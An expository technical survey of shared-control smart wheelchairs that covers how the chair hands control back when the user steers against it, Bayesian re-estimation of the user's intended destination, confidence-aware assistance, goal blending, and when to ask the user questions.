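The quickest way to withdraw assistance is to set *a* to zero at once. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020), a robotics paper, calls this all-or-none approach control switching.

Urdiales and colleagues designed their chair to avoid switching control between the user and the software. They argue that switching makes the chair change course abruptly, and that people who can't tell when they might lose control don't feel in charge. They also argue that users who choose when to hand over control may stop attempting difficult manoeuvres. Most of this argument concerns the software taking control, whereas a user who is fighting the chair presumably wants control back. The researchers also didn't test a chair that switched control, so they have no direct evidence that patients would have found it worse.

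Their point about abruptness still applies. If the user is pulling fully back with *a* at 0.8, setting *a* to zero changes the output from 0.6 of full speed towards door A to full speed backwards. The kit's manufacturer, LUCI (2021), explains in a safety report that the kit does not brake hard even for a detected hazard, because hard braking could tip the chair or throw its occupant. A sudden reversal could do the same unless the motor controller smooths it.

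A fade avoids the jolt, but the chair keeps moving the wrong way for longer. If *a* falls steadily from 0.8 to 0 over two seconds, then after *t* seconds

*a* = 0.8 − 0.4*t*

output = 2*a* − 1 = 0.6 − 0.8*t*

The output reaches zero after 0.75 seconds. The chair keeps moving towards A until then, and afterwards it accelerates back towards B. If full speed is half a metre per second, the chair travels another 11 centimetres towards A before stopping. By comparison, a chair at that speed covers half a metre if the user takes one second to notice the mistake.

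The fade takes longer to stop the chair when the user pulls back more weakly. With a quarter pull, the chair doesn't stop until *a* has fallen to 0.2, which takes 1.5 seconds. If the user pushes fully left instead of back, the commands never cancel, and the chair travels 40 centimetres along a tightening curve during the fade. That is nearly half the width of the doorway in the Rome trials.

A fade also creates a risk when the chair comes to a standstill. The user may take this as success and let go of the joystick. But *a* is still 0.5 and the autonomy command still points to A, so under plain linear blending the chair sets off towards A again at half speed.

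A better method may be to remove the autonomy command first and then restore the user's full speed. The software keeps *a* at 0.8 while it reduces the autonomy command to zero over half a second. It lowers *a* only after that, so the chair gradually returns to following the joystick at full strength. The table compares this method with the two-second fade, ignoring the chair's response delay.

| User's pull | Fading *a* over 2 s | Removing the autonomy command over 0.5 s |
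|---|---|---|
| Full | Stops after 0.75 s and 0.11 m | Stops after 0.38 s and 0.06 m |
| Half | Stops after 1.17 s and 0.20 m | Stops after 0.44 s and 0.08 m |
| A quarter | Stops after 1.50 s and 0.28 m | Stops after 0.47 s and 0.09 m |

With this method, a weak pull works almost as fast as a strong one. After half a second, letting go of the stick also leaves the chair stationary. The change is still fairly abrupt, so a designer would have to test it with someone in the chair.

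The third option is to bring the chair to a gentle stop and then give the user manual control. According to LUCI, its system does this when it detects certain faults, alerting the user with sounds and lights before letting them carry on without assistance. Stopping makes the change of control obvious. The software can also wait for the joystick to return to the centre before handing over control, so that a hard pull against the assistance doesn't become a sudden reversal.

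Stopping the chair is inconvenient in a busy corridor and may be dangerous in a lift doorway. Someone with a spasm may also be unable to centre the stick. It seems better to remove the autonomy command quickly when the user is steering steadily and has room to move. Stopping makes more sense when the space is tight or the user is steering erratically.

### Override buttons

A user can also end the dispute by pressing a button, so the software doesn't have to interpret the joystick. LUCI's button is above the joystick. According to the company, pressing it suspends collision and drop-off protection for 20 seconds, or until the user presses it again, while a blue light blinks. The company wants its product to be one where "the user always wins in a disagreement" and encourages people to use the button, since they may need to push a door open with the footplate, touch the dashboard when parking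 in a van, or wedge the chair against a surface to transfer out of it.

Users also need the override button when LUCI reacts to an obstacle that isn't there. The company puts the false-positive rate that would force an experienced user to override the system at about 4 per cent.

This button would be a poor way to correct a wrong destination because it suspends the safeguard layer. A user who wants to stop a chair heading for door A needs a button that cancels the goal but leaves collision protection on.

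The chair in the 2026 study separates its buttons in a similar way. The REACT button turns off REACT's steering but leaves LUCI running, while the LUCI button turns off both. Loke and colleagues let each participant choose how the REACT button worked. With a manual toggle, REACT stays off until the user turns it on again. With an opt-out, REACT is on by default, and a press turns it off for 30 seconds. Each participant kept their chosen setting throughout the study, but the paper doesn't report who chose which.

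The buttons could also be external switches, placed wherever the user could reach them. This matters in a conflict, because a user whose only good hand is pulling the joystick back can't easily press a button beside it.

With the toggle, a user may forget to turn assistance back on, whereas the opt-out restores it automatically, whether or not the user is ready. Automatic return is usually safer for a safeguard layer, because a user who forgets to turn the layer back on could drive off a kerb unprotected.

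If the software has the wrong goal, the conflict can restart when assistance returns automatically. Suppose the user presses a 30-second opt-out at door B and starts turning in. If the software still has door A as its goal when the time runs out, it will pull the user back out of the doorway. A quick driver may be through by then, but one of the Rome patients took more than three minutes on an early run into the room, long enough for the opt-out to expire six times. REACT avoids this problem because it has no destination to return to.

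### How the CoNav Chair gives way

The CoNav Chair, a research wheelchair from the University of Michigan, withdraws and restores assistance continuously. The chair drives to a destination the user picks on a screen, but the user can change its speed or direction at any time with the joystick. According to the *CoNav Chair* design paper, each press increases the weight of the user's input, and control gradually returns to the software as presses become less frequent. The planner avoids obstacles throughout.

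The printed formula for the user's weight is 1 − e^*k*, where *k* is the number of control signals in a set period. This can't be right, because the weight should lie between 0 and 1, and the formula gives a negative number for any positive *k*. The intended formula may be 1 − e^(−*k*), which would give the user a weight of 0.63 after one signal and 0.95 after three.

How much control the user gets back also depends on what the software counts as a signal. If it counts separate presses, a user who pulls the stick back and holds it there gets less control than one who taps it repeatedly. If it counts every reading from a deflected stick, a steady pull quickly gives the user almost full control.

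In the *CoNav Chair* usability study, 21 healthy adults drove through a narrow corridor twice in each of three modes. They had to zigzag around whiteboards and inflatable mannequins over a straight-line distance of about 25 metres.

| | Manual | Autonomous | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total collisions | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Average completion time | 92.1 s | 72.8 s | 72.5 s |
| Joystick use | 61% | None | 14% |
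| Runs cut short by a collision | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Participants who liked it best | 6 | 0 | 15 |

The planner drove badly in this corridor in autonomous mode, but fairly brief use of the joystick in shared mode prevented most of its collisions. So people can correct a chair's path without taking over the whole drive.

The advantage over manual driving is less certain. The difference between 18 and 27 collisions was not statistically significant. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because everyone drove manually first and in shared mode last. The average times leave out the runs that ended early, and more of those were in shared mode.

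Several participants noticed a delay between moving the joystick and feeling the chair respond. One reported pushing more "just to correct the direction", and others said they overcorrected and the chair then jerked. The researchers mainly blame the hardware. But on a chair that gives more weight to frequent input, a delay could make the overcorrection worse, because the extra pushes also increase the user's share of control.

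The study didn't include trials with a wrong destination. If a user selected the wrong room or changed their mind, their corrections would bend the path, but nothing in the published weighting rule would change the destination. Once they stopped correcting, the chair would turn back towards the room selected on the screen. The user would have to keep steering all the way or select a new destination.

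### When assistance may resume

A chair that has withdrawn its help needs a rule for offering it again. It could wait until the software has a new goal estimate, but that estimate has to take account of the user's opposition. If the software still gives door A a probability of 0.9 and uses that probability directly as the assistance weight *a*, the weight will return to 0.9 immediately.

Another rule is to wait until the user and the software have agreed for a set time, such as three seconds. The software must check agreement by comparing the joystick command with the autonomy command rather than the output, since the output always matches the joystick when *a* is zero.

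Even a proper comparison can wrongly suggest that the user agrees with the chair's old plan. Suppose the user overshoots door B, backs up too far, and then drives forward for three seconds to line up with the doorway. Driving forward also matches the old route to door A, so the chair resumes driving there. The software should count input as agreement only where the routes to the possible goals differ, or exclude door A until the user has gone somewhere else.

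Users give the clearest permission when they request help, by pressing a button or selecting a destination. This works well for people who can operate the control and remember what it does. For others, a carer could make the request, or the chair could offer help again after a period of steady driving.

The user should know that the assistance has returned, however it returns. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke studied Rolland, a wheelchair that steers around an obstacle and then steers back by itself, changing modes without an explicit command. Mode confusion occurs when a machine behaves in a way that its user's understanding of it does not allow. Bredereke looked for such mismatches by comparing a model of the program's actual behaviour with a model of one user's understanding, based on an interview.

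A user who thinks the goal assistance is still off will probably interpret the first unexpected turn as a fault or a new conflict. A tone or light before the assistance's weight increases would help, as would increasing the weight gradually and stopping if the user steers against it. The tablet in the 2026 study showed whether REACT was on and which way it was steering. A chair that assists towards a destination should also show the destination, so that the user can reject door A before the chair moves towards it.

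### Users who cannot drive unaided

LUCI says in its safety report that its worst failure leaves a wheelchair "no more dangerous than a wheelchair without LUCI". That is reassuring only for someone who can safely drive a wheelchair without LUCI. The University of Bremen's *T2-Rolland* project page notes that people with tremor or spasms often don't use a powered wheelchair, or aren't allowed to, because they might endanger themselves or others. For them, handing back control removes the assistance that made it possible to use the chair.

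How much help such a user needs can depend on the place. In the Rome corridor, some people with major cognitive disabilities often drifted towards the wall, but Urdiales and colleagues report that the safeguard layer prevented collisions even without steering assistance. At door B, the hardest point of the trip, two patients needed more help from the chair than an equal share of control gave them, so it would be a poor place for the chair to withdraw its help.

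One alternative is to replace the goal assistance with local help. The chair would stop steering for door A but still help the user through whichever opening they were pushing towards. This requires assuming much less about the user's intent than guessing a destination does, though the chair could still choose the wrong opening where two doors are close together.

A therapist could set a minimum level of help for each person in advance. The Rome chair has a related setting that lets caregivers raise the user's factor from 0.5 to, for example, 0.75 for somebody in good physical and cognitive condition. But if the minimum help kept steering the chair towards the old goal, the conflict would continue, so the minimum should apply only to local steering and collision protection.

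If local help isn't enough, the chair should stop somewhere safe and alert a carer. The chair is then no longer taking the user to the wrong room, but the user still can't get to the right one alone.

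## Working out the goal again from the opposing input

After a conflict, a chair's software has to revise its estimate of where the user is going before the chair can help again. The user's opposing pushes are the main evidence for this estimate.

### Overturning the belief in door A

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of door A after each push:

new P(A) = P(A) × L(A) / [P(A) × L(A) + P(B) × L(B)]

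P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities before the push. L(A) is the likelihood of the push, meaning how probable it would be if the user wanted door A, and L(B) is the same for door B.

Suppose the software gives A a probability of 95 per cent. The user then pushes left, which has a likelihood of 0.3 under A and 0.6 under B. The probability of A falls to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.03), or about 90 per cent.

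A probability of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1 in favour of A, and each push that is twice as likely under B as under A halves those odds. After four such pushes the odds still slightly favour A, at 1.19 to 1, and the fifth makes B more likely. If the software starts at 99.9 per cent, the odds are 999 to 1 and B becomes more likely after ten pushes.

| Opposing samples | Probability of A, starting at 95% | Probability of A, starting at 99.9% |
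|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 99% |
| 5 | 37% | 97% |
| 7 | 13% | 89% |
| 10 | 2% | 49% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 20% |

The two starting points look almost the same on a display, but the second takes twice as much opposition to overturn.

The chair can stop steering towards A well before B becomes the more probable goal. If it assists only when a goal's probability is above 80 per cent, as Fu and colleagues' robot arm does, a chair that starts with A at 95 per cent stops steering towards A after three samples and starts steering towards B after seven. In between, the user drives without goal assistance.

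The likelihoods have to come from a model of how people steer. Fu and colleagues base theirs on the angle between the user's push and the motion that would serve each goal:

likelihood is proportional to exp[*s* × (cosine of the angle + 1)]

The constant *s* sets how quickly the belief changes. If A is straight ahead and B is fully left, a full push to the left is twice as likely under B as under A when *s* is 0.69. But a push halfway between the two fits both equally well and leaves the belief unchanged, so the software can't infer that a user who steers diagonally is heading for B.

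A model like this also assumes that every user aims equally well. If someone's hand drifts to the right, the drift will be counted as evidence for doors on the right. Song and colleagues describe an older Bayesian method for wheelchairs that accounts for each user's characteristics, which should reduce this error.

### Twenty readings of one push

The count of five assumes that the samples are independent, so that each adds new information. Successive joystick readings are not independent. If the software reads the stick 20 times a second, a spasm lasting 0.3 seconds produces six nearly identical readings. Treating them as six separate pieces of evidence would cut the probability of A from 95 to 23 per cent.

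One correction is to give each reading less weight. If a push typically stays the same for about a second, 20 readings are worth roughly one independent sample, so each should divide the odds by the twentieth root of 2, about 1.035. The spasm then leaves the probability of A at 94 per cent. But a steady push to the left now takes 4.25 seconds to overturn a probability of 95 per cent, and at half a metre per second the chair could travel more than two metres in that time. Even this weight may be too high, because a user with a consistent steering error will repeat it throughout the manoeuvre.

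Fu and colleagues average the input over one second before calculating the likelihoods. If a user pushes forward for 0.7 seconds and jerks fully left for 0.3, the average points only 23 degrees left, which still favours A. Averaging doesn't make the samples independent, though, because at 20 readings a second, each average shares 19 of its 20 readings with the next.

A designer can also limit how much old evidence the user has to overcome. The table assumes independent samples that are each twice as likely under B.

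| Method | Samples to overturn 95% | Samples to overturn 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayes' rule | 5 | 10 |
| No probability above 95% | 5 | 5, since the belief stops at 95% |
| Forgetting a fifth of the old evidence at each update | 3 | 5 |
| Resetting to equal probabilities after a conflict | 1 | 1 |

The cap, which Fu and colleagues use, prevents a long approach from building up more certainty than a user can undo. It works less well when there are more goals. With five goals, the other four share the remaining 5 per cent. If B has a quarter of that, the leading goal is 76 times as likely as B, and B needs seven samples. A minimum probability for every goal would protect B more directly.

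Forgetting raises the old odds to a power below one, here 0.8, before each update, so recent pushes count most. But it also weakens the belief when a push adds no new information. On a straight stretch where every push fits both doors, ten updates would reduce a 95 per cent belief in A to 58 per cent, even if the user had wanted A all along.

A reset happens only after the conflict detector raises an alarm, so it does not affect ordinary driving. It should set the doors to equal probabilities rather than to the user's usual habits, because this user goes to A on most days and would have to overcome A's lead again. It seems better to apply the pushes that set off the alarm to the new probabilities than to discard them and make the user repeat them. If the alarm was false, because the user was only steering round a trolley, the reset erases a correct belief and the chair will need a few more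 pushes to recover it.

### When the user wants neither door

None of these methods helps if the user wants to go somewhere that isn't on the list. Suppose the user wants a lavatory behind the chair and pulls back and to the right. People heading for door A or door B would rarely do this, so the likelihood of each pull is 0.02 under A and 0.01 under B. If the doors start out equally likely, five such pulls raise the probability of A to 97 per cent, even though the pulls fit A very badly.

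Scaling the probabilities to add up to one keeps the ratio between A and B but discards how tiny both likelihoods were. The robot arm that became stuck between a drawer and a notepad failed this way. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) write in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that such methods treat human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them is.

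A simple remedy is to add "somewhere else" to the list of possible destinations. Software can't predict how someone heading for an unknown place will steer, so it could treat eight directions of push as equally likely, at 0.125 each. If A starts at 94 per cent, B at 5 and "somewhere else" at 1, three pulls back and to the right raise "somewhere else" to 72 per cent. The chair should then stop assisting, though the user's destination is still unknown. But erratic steering towards A can be mistaken for steering somewhere else.

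### Measuring whether any goal fits

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues developed a more graded version of this idea, Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021). They built it for robot arms and tested it only on a simulated arm.

CASA gives each known intent a cost. For reaching a goal, the cost can be the robot's distance from that goal, added up over every step of the movement. The software then compares what has happened so far with the cheapest possible route:

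excess cost = cost so far + cheapest cost of finishing from here − cheapest cost of the whole movement

A user who heads straight for the goal has an excess cost near zero, and detours increase it. The confidence in each intent is

confidence = *t* × *k* / [2 × (*λ* + excess cost)]

Here *t* is the number of time steps so far and *k* is the number of dimensions in which the robot can act, which would be two for a wheelchair (speed and turning). The constant *λ* comes from a prior that favours low confidence, and keeps the result finite when the excess is zero. Multiplying by *t* accounts for small errors accumulating over a long movement.

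These confidences don't have to add up to one, so all of them can be low together. CASA picks the most probable intent and sets its assistance weight from the confidence in that intent:

*a* = 1 − 1 / confidence, or zero if the confidence is 1 or less

For example, if we ignore *λ*, an excess cost of 2 over ten time steps on a wheelchair gives a confidence of 5 and an assistance weight of 0.8. An excess of 5 gives a confidence of 2 and a weight of 0.5. At an excess of 10 or more, the user has full control.

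Measuring the same distances in centimetres would make the excess a hundred times larger and the confidence a hundred times smaller, so the robot would hardly ever help. A designer adapting CASA to a wheelchair would therefore have to scale the costs so that a confidence of 1 marks the point where assistance should stop.

If the confidence in every intent falls below a threshold, CASA classifies the user's behavior as new. It can then prompt the user for demonstrations, learn a cost function from them and add the new intent to its list.

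Zurek and colleagues first traced an ideal path to a goal that was not on the robot's list. The robot's belief in one of the listed goals quickly rose to 1, so a rule based on belief would have taken all control from the user. CASA would have left the user in full control because confidence in every listed goal stayed so low.

They then recruited 11 people, most with a technical background, to steer the simulated arm with a keyboard. The tasks were to reach a goal on the robot's list, reach a goal not on the list, and pour from a cup, which the robot had no model of. Participants worked without assistance, with CASA, and with a standard blending program that helped more as the arm approached its predicted goal.

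When the robot knew the goal, CASA reduced key presses and deviation from the intended path compared with no assistance, and it did about as well as standard blending. On the two unknown tasks, before any learning, it led to significantly fewer key presses (*p* = 0.0005) and less deviation (*p* = 0.005) than standard blending. Its results on these tasks were almost the same as with no assistance, as expected when the program correctly withdraws its help.

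In the pouring task, standard blending scored well for efficient, smooth movement because it forced users towards the wrong goal and prevented them from pouring. A wheelchair could likewise score well by driving smoothly to the wrong room.

After five demonstrations of each of the two new tasks, CASA reduced effort on both compared with no assistance, but it didn't make movements to the new goal more accurate. Five demonstrations are a reasonable requirement for teaching a robot to pour, but a wheelchair user who wants to get to the toilet needs help on the first trip.

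Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator pursuing a known intent might appear to be doing something new. This is a bigger problem on a wheelchair than in their study. A user with a strong tremor who is heading for A will build up excess cost all the way, and CASA may withdraw its help from the person who needs it most. Basing *λ* and the cost scale on that user's successful trips would help, but would slow detection when the goal really is wrong.

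The opposite mistake is possible too. Bobu and colleagues point out that a person's input may fit the goals a robot already has fairly well, even though the person wants something else. If the user wants to reach a noticeboard just beside door A, every push will fit door A until the last metre.

### Adding goals during the trip

The changing list of goals that Fu and colleagues described in September 2026 is a particle filter, which represents uncertainty as a set of weighted guesses. Each guess, or particle, is a task such as "open the oven". The language model generates each new set of guesses from the objects in view and the goals the user has completed or rejected.

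The model proposes many goals in parallel, and the software groups those that mean the same thing. The grouping stops when the estimated chance that another proposal would fall into an existing group reaches 95 per cent. The estimate is one minus the share of proposals that have appeared only once, so 40 proposals would be enough if two of them had appeared only once. The software then drops the proposals that appeared only once and gives each remaining goal a starting probability proportional to how often the model proposed it.

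On a wheelchair, this could add the lavatory to a list that contained only A and B. But dropping singletons removes the least likely destinations, which a fixed list also tends to miss. A user who wants to look out of a particular window might have to steer against the chair for a while before the window appears on the list.

The method tests for a missing goal by stopping the assistance when the input is more than 90 degrees from the motion for every goal. On a wheelchair, this test would miss many cases. With A straight ahead and B fully left, only a quarter of all directions would stop the assistance. A push to the front right still counts as fitting A, and a straight pull back counts as evidence for B because it is exactly 90 degrees from B. CASA could detect the poor fit in these cases if the deviation continued.

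In the study with 12 participants, the particle filter succeeded more often and took less total time on familiar kinds of task than two other programs built on large AI models. CASPER, the program that one participant criticised for interrupting, inferred goals less accurately, and users often had to override it until it found the right one. On tasks the programs had no prepared skills for, the particle filter reached 100 per cent success by the third attempt, helped by recordings of how each user had done the task before. SAPS, the other program, succeeded about 67 per cent of the time, even though its users told it their goal aloud.

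These results come from a robot arm on a table with markers on the objects, and the participants' average age was 22. The assistance weight was also low, so a wrong guess hindered them little. Each wrong guess would hinder a wheelchair user more if they needed a weight of 0.5.

### Planning without settling on a door

Wheelchair researchers have also tried to avoid committing to a single goal. In *A decision-theoretic approach for the collaborative control of a smart wheelchair*, Ghorbel, Pineau and colleagues (2018) used a partially observable Markov decision process, a way of choosing actions when the software can't directly observe something that matters. Their planner combines commands from the user and the robot controller, and accounts for uncertainty about the user's intent, the command and the surroundings.

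This approach lets the chair take into account the consequences of a wrong guess. Suppose that, as the chair approaches door B, the software estimates a 60 per cent probability that the user wants A and a 40 per cent probability that the user wants B. Carrying on at full speed loses ten seconds if the user wants B and has to come back. Slowing down loses three seconds if the user wants A. Neither choice loses time otherwise. The expected loss is 4 seconds for carrying on and 1.8 for slowing, so the chair should slow down even though A is more likely. With these invented figures, slowing is the better choice whenever B's probability is above 23 per cent.

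Ghorbel and colleagues tested their planner on a real SmartWheeler chair with eight users, and report better usability and more efficient navigation. They measured these gains for the collaborative control as a whole, so the results do not show how quickly the planner recovers from a wrong destination. The planner also depends on the probability it assigns to each destination. If it gives destination B only 1 per cent, the chair will drive straight past it.

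### Steering as a request for a nearby goal

Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, do not use a list of destinations. Their software treats steering as a request to move a goal that is always two metres from the chair. Blending happens when the software chooses the goal's position, and an ordinary planner then drives towards it with full control of the motors.

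The software keeps track of the angle between the chair's heading and the goal:

new angle = old angle + steering rate × Δ*t* − turning rate × Δ*t*

The steering rate is how fast the user's push swings the goal round, the turning rate is how fast the chair is turning, and Δ*t* is the time between updates, a twentieth of a second at their sampling rate. Suppose a full push to the left swings the goal by 90 degrees a second. After half a second, if the chair hasn't started to turn, the goal is 45 degrees to the left, about 1.4 metres ahead and 1.4 metres to the side. As the chair turns towards it, the angle shrinks to zero and the chair drives straight on in the new direction.

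The software averages the user's goals over the last second to smooth out noise. If the averaged goal is too close to an obstacle, the software shifts it in a direction that combines moving away from the obstacle with the way the user has been moving the goal. Moving away from the obstacle gets 1.1 times as much weight.

Twenty students drove a simulated wheelchair with a gamepad, using both goal blending and a command-blending system based on the Málaga method. Half used goal blending first. The students tried to follow a path that was marked on the ground but was not given to either system. It led through a clear doorway and then through one with two people standing near it.

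At the clear doorway, the systems performed about equally. At the crowded one, participants using goal blending stayed significantly closer to the path, steered for less of the time and finished sooner. They had to back up 0.12 times on average, compared with 2.29 times with command blending. If 20 people had each done one run, both averages would be multiples of 0.05, and neither is. They are consistent with 2 and 39 backups among 17 people, so some runs may be missing.

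The difference arose because the marked path turned right just before the crowded doorway. The command-blending system scored that turn as unsafe and effectively ignored it. Goal blending treated it as a request for a new goal and let the planner find a safe route there. Participants generally agreed that goal blending was responsive and disagreed that command blending was, but they knew which system they were using, which may have influenced their ratings.

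Goal blending could help the user in the corridor because it doesn't have to overturn an estimate that the user wants A. A push to the left moves the goal towards door B immediately. But the study didn't test this case, because neither system was heading for a wrong destination. Goal blending also does little to help a user who has already passed the door. In the experiment, pulling back only braked the chair, and participants had to press a button to select reverse and then back up manually.

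Users also have to keep steering, and Jiang and colleagues think the workload is still fairly high. They suggest that a more distant goal might reduce it but expect the chair would then be less responsive. With the goal two metres away, the method can help a user through a doorway but can't take over a long trip for someone who is tired.

### When the push is a reaction to the chair

Most goal estimates treat a push as a sign of where the user wants to go, but users also push to compensate for what the chair is doing. The chair's guess therefore influences the push, which the software then uses to make its next guess.

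Suppose door B is 45 degrees to the left and a third door, C, is 90 degrees to the left. The chair is steering straight ahead for A with *a* at 0.5, so a user who wants B has to push fully left, which points at C. If the software switches to C and steers fully left, the user has to push straight forward to head for B, and that points at A. The software could alternate between A and C without ever selecting B, even though the user has steered sensibly for B throughout.

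CASA has a related weakness if its cost uses only distance from the goal, because that cost depends on where the machine has been, which the assistance helps to determine. A wheelchair might, for example, have driven straight towards A for ten seconds at half a metre per second and be five metres away when the user pulls fully back. With distances in metres, *λ* set to 1 and two updates a second, the assistance weight is 0.95. The pull therefore barely slows the chair, and the confidence falls slowly because the chair still moves as if the user wanted A. By this calculation the chair takes 4.5 seconds to begin moving back, after travelling another 1.3 metres towards A. A longer approach would increase the delay. The problem didn't arise in Zurek and colleagues' experiments on unknown tasks because the confidence was low from the start and the user already had control.

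Adding a penalty for pushing away from the goal would speed this up. A more general correction is to estimate how likely the push is given both the goal and what the chair is doing. The framework from Bobu and colleagues allows for this, since its likelihood depends on the robot's command as well as the person's aim. In the example with three doors, software that accounted for the chair pulling straight ahead could recognise a full push to the left as what a user wanting B would need to do.

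That works only if the user compensates. A new user who wants C may push towards it without compensating, which produces the same full push to the left. Bobu and colleagues don't cover the case where each side reasons about how the other will respond, which they say would need game theory. In their setting, a person usually gives a demonstration or corrects a robot whose behaviour is already apparent, but a wheelchair user may push against the chair for many seconds while it keeps adjusting to the push.

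Removing the goal assistance first and estimating the goal afterwards is more practical. Once *a* is zero, the user no longer has to cancel a pull towards A, so the direction of the push is easier to interpret. The software could treat the earlier pushes as evidence against A without using them to choose between B and C. It should ignore input from the first moments after the change, when the user may still be pushing hard out of habit.

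People who can't steer safely without help don't have this option, because some assistance is active whenever they drive. For them, the software could learn from past trips how they push at different assistance weights. But the chair will have had the right destination on most of those trips, so the recordings will contain few examples of how they push when it has the wrong one.

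## Asking the user, and choosing between the responses

A chair that has stopped steering towards door A may still be unable to determine whether its user wants door B. One question can settle that, if the user understands it and has a way to reply.

### What to ask, and how the user can reply

When the software can't tell why the user is steering against it, it can safely ask "Shall I stop helping?", because the answer is useful whether the user objects to the door the chair is heading for or to its route round a trolley. The answer to "The door on the left, or the one ahead?" also tells the chair where to go, but the user needs a third option, "neither", in case they want the lavatory instead. An open question, such as "Where do you want to go?", allows for any destination but is the most demanding, because the user has to name the place and the software has to recognise the name.

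Doshi and Roy (2008), in *Spoken Language Interaction with Model Uncertainty*, built a program for a robotic wheelchair that asks open questions, yes-or-no questions and what they call meta-queries. A meta-query tells the user how confident the software is and asks what it should do. It might begin "I think you definitely want me to go to the printer" and then ask whether to go there. When the software is less confident, it words the query to show this, and a cautious user can tell it to check first. From the answers, the software learns how much this user minds a wrong destination compared with an extra question.

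Speech is not always a good way to answer. The program's speech recogniser confused "coffee" with "copy", and the coffee machine and the copier were different destinations. The joystick may be better, since the user's hand is already on it. Once the chair has stopped and the stick has returned to the centre, a push to the left could mean B, a push forward A, and a pull back neither. The chair has to stay still while it waits, or the same push will both answer the question and drive the chair. A sip-and-puff user could sip for one door and puff for the other. Chacon Quesada and Demiris, in *Augmented reality control of smart wheelchair using eye-gaze–enabled selection of affordances*, propose a headset that lets people with limited mobility choose the chair's actions by looking. They designed it for giving commands, but a user could also answer a question by looking at a door.

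The chair should usually slow down or stop before it asks. If the question and answer take five seconds, a chair moving at half a metre per second covers 2.5 metres and may pass the door it is asking about. At a fifth of that speed, it covers half a metre. Slowing may be enough in an open corridor, but a full stop is better near the doorway. Stopping also lets the user think without having to steer.

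### Users who find questions hard

A question helps least when the user can't understand or remember it. Someone with dementia may not connect "left or ahead?" with the doors, or may forget the question before answering. Such a user might also say yes to anything, so if the chair has wrongly guessed the far door, asking "Do you want the far door?" would confirm the mistake. Offering both doors avoids suggesting an answer, and asking again with the doors in the other order would show whether the user always picks the last one mentioned.

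The chair should ask through a screen or vibration if the user has hearing loss or the corridor is noisy, and through sound if the user has impaired vision. Some users understand the question but take a long time to reply, so the chair should never treat silence as a yes.

Repeated questions are a burden even for people who answer easily. Four people tried Doshi and Roy's program in sessions of 20 to 25 minutes. It completed all 57 requests and never tried to drive to a wrong place, but it asked at least one meta-query in 79 per cent of the conversations in the first half of the sessions and 48 per cent in the second half. It did so for 76 per cent of requests when a user asked for a place the first time, and for 25 per cent (two of eight requests) the third time. Doshi and Roy caution that the trials were too small for strong conclusions.

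The drop is welcome, but it could cause a problem in the corridor. A chair that has learnt that its user nearly always wants door A will stop asking about A, even on the day the user wants B. The chair should therefore be allowed to ask during a conflict, even when its experience would otherwise rule the question out. Doshi and Roy's program asked before a trip, and they assumed in its model that users rarely change their request before reaching the destination. They did not test asking someone who was already steering against the chair.

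Hemachandra and Walter, in *Learning Semantic Maps Through Dialog for a Voice-Commandable Wheelchair*, describe a chair that asks targeted questions to work out which places its user's descriptions refer to. If the chair asked these questions during a tour of the building, rather than during a conflict over steering, it could add the lavatory to its list of known places before the user needs to go there.

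### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose that driving to the wrong door costs the user 20 seconds and a question costs 5. If *q* is the probability that the chair's leading guess is wrong, acting on the guess costs 20*q* seconds on average. The chair should ask when

20*q* > 5, so when *q* > 0.25

| Belief in the two doors | Average cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
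| 60/40 | 8 s | 5 s | Ask |
| 75/25 | 5 s | 5 s | Either |
| 90/10 | 2 s | 5 s | Act |

This assumes that the chair always interprets the answer correctly. If it misinterprets one answer in ten and acts on the mistake, asking loses 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7 seconds on average, which is still worthwhile at 60/40. If it misinterprets three in ten, asking loses 11 seconds and is worse than guessing. Handing back control is then probably better than either.

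The calculation also leaves out most of a wrong turn's effects on the user. If being driven to the wrong room distresses the user as much as another 40 seconds of delay would, the wrong turn is equivalent to a 60-second delay. The threshold then falls to about 8 per cent, and the chair should ask even at 90/10. Loss of trust is harder to include, because a user who switches the assistance off after one bad trip loses its help on every later trip. However, the fifth question of the morning may annoy the user more than a five-second delay would. If a question counts as ten seconds of delay and distress is again left out, the threshold is 50 per cent, and a chair choosing between two doors would never ask.

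In one of their simulations, Doshi and Roy modelled a very demanding user, with a penalty of 500 points for a wrong destination and 1 point for confirming a correct guess. If the user's answers were reliable, asking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeded about 0.2 per cent. The difference between 0.2 and 25 per cent comes entirely from the penalties, so a designer should set them with the user rather than copy them from a paper.

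This calculation, like the planner that Ghorbel and colleagues tested, depends on how accurate the software's own probabilities are. After a conflict alarm, it should use the new estimate, not the one that led to the conflict.

The same reasoning helps with timing. Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, prompt the user of a robot arm when

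expected loss = sum over goals of [probability × (value of the best action for that goal − value of the planned action)]

exceeds a threshold. They measure value by squared distance from the goal, but seconds work too. Well before door B, driving forward is the best action for either door, so the expected loss is zero even at 60/40. At B, driving on costs 20 seconds if the user wants B, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8 seconds. A chair that needs five seconds for the question should therefore ask about 2.5 metres before B, or slow down on the approach.

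### Showing the guess early

A display can show users that the robot has guessed the wrong goal before they have to work against it. Mullen and colleagues gave users of their seven-jointed arm two kinds of feedback. An augmented reality headset, which draws graphics over the wearer's view, showed the path to each candidate goal. Paths to likely goals turned from grey to orange, and those to rejected goals faded out. A wristband squeezed the user's wrist when the robot needed guidance and vibrated on opposite sides to suggest a useful direction, such as left or right.

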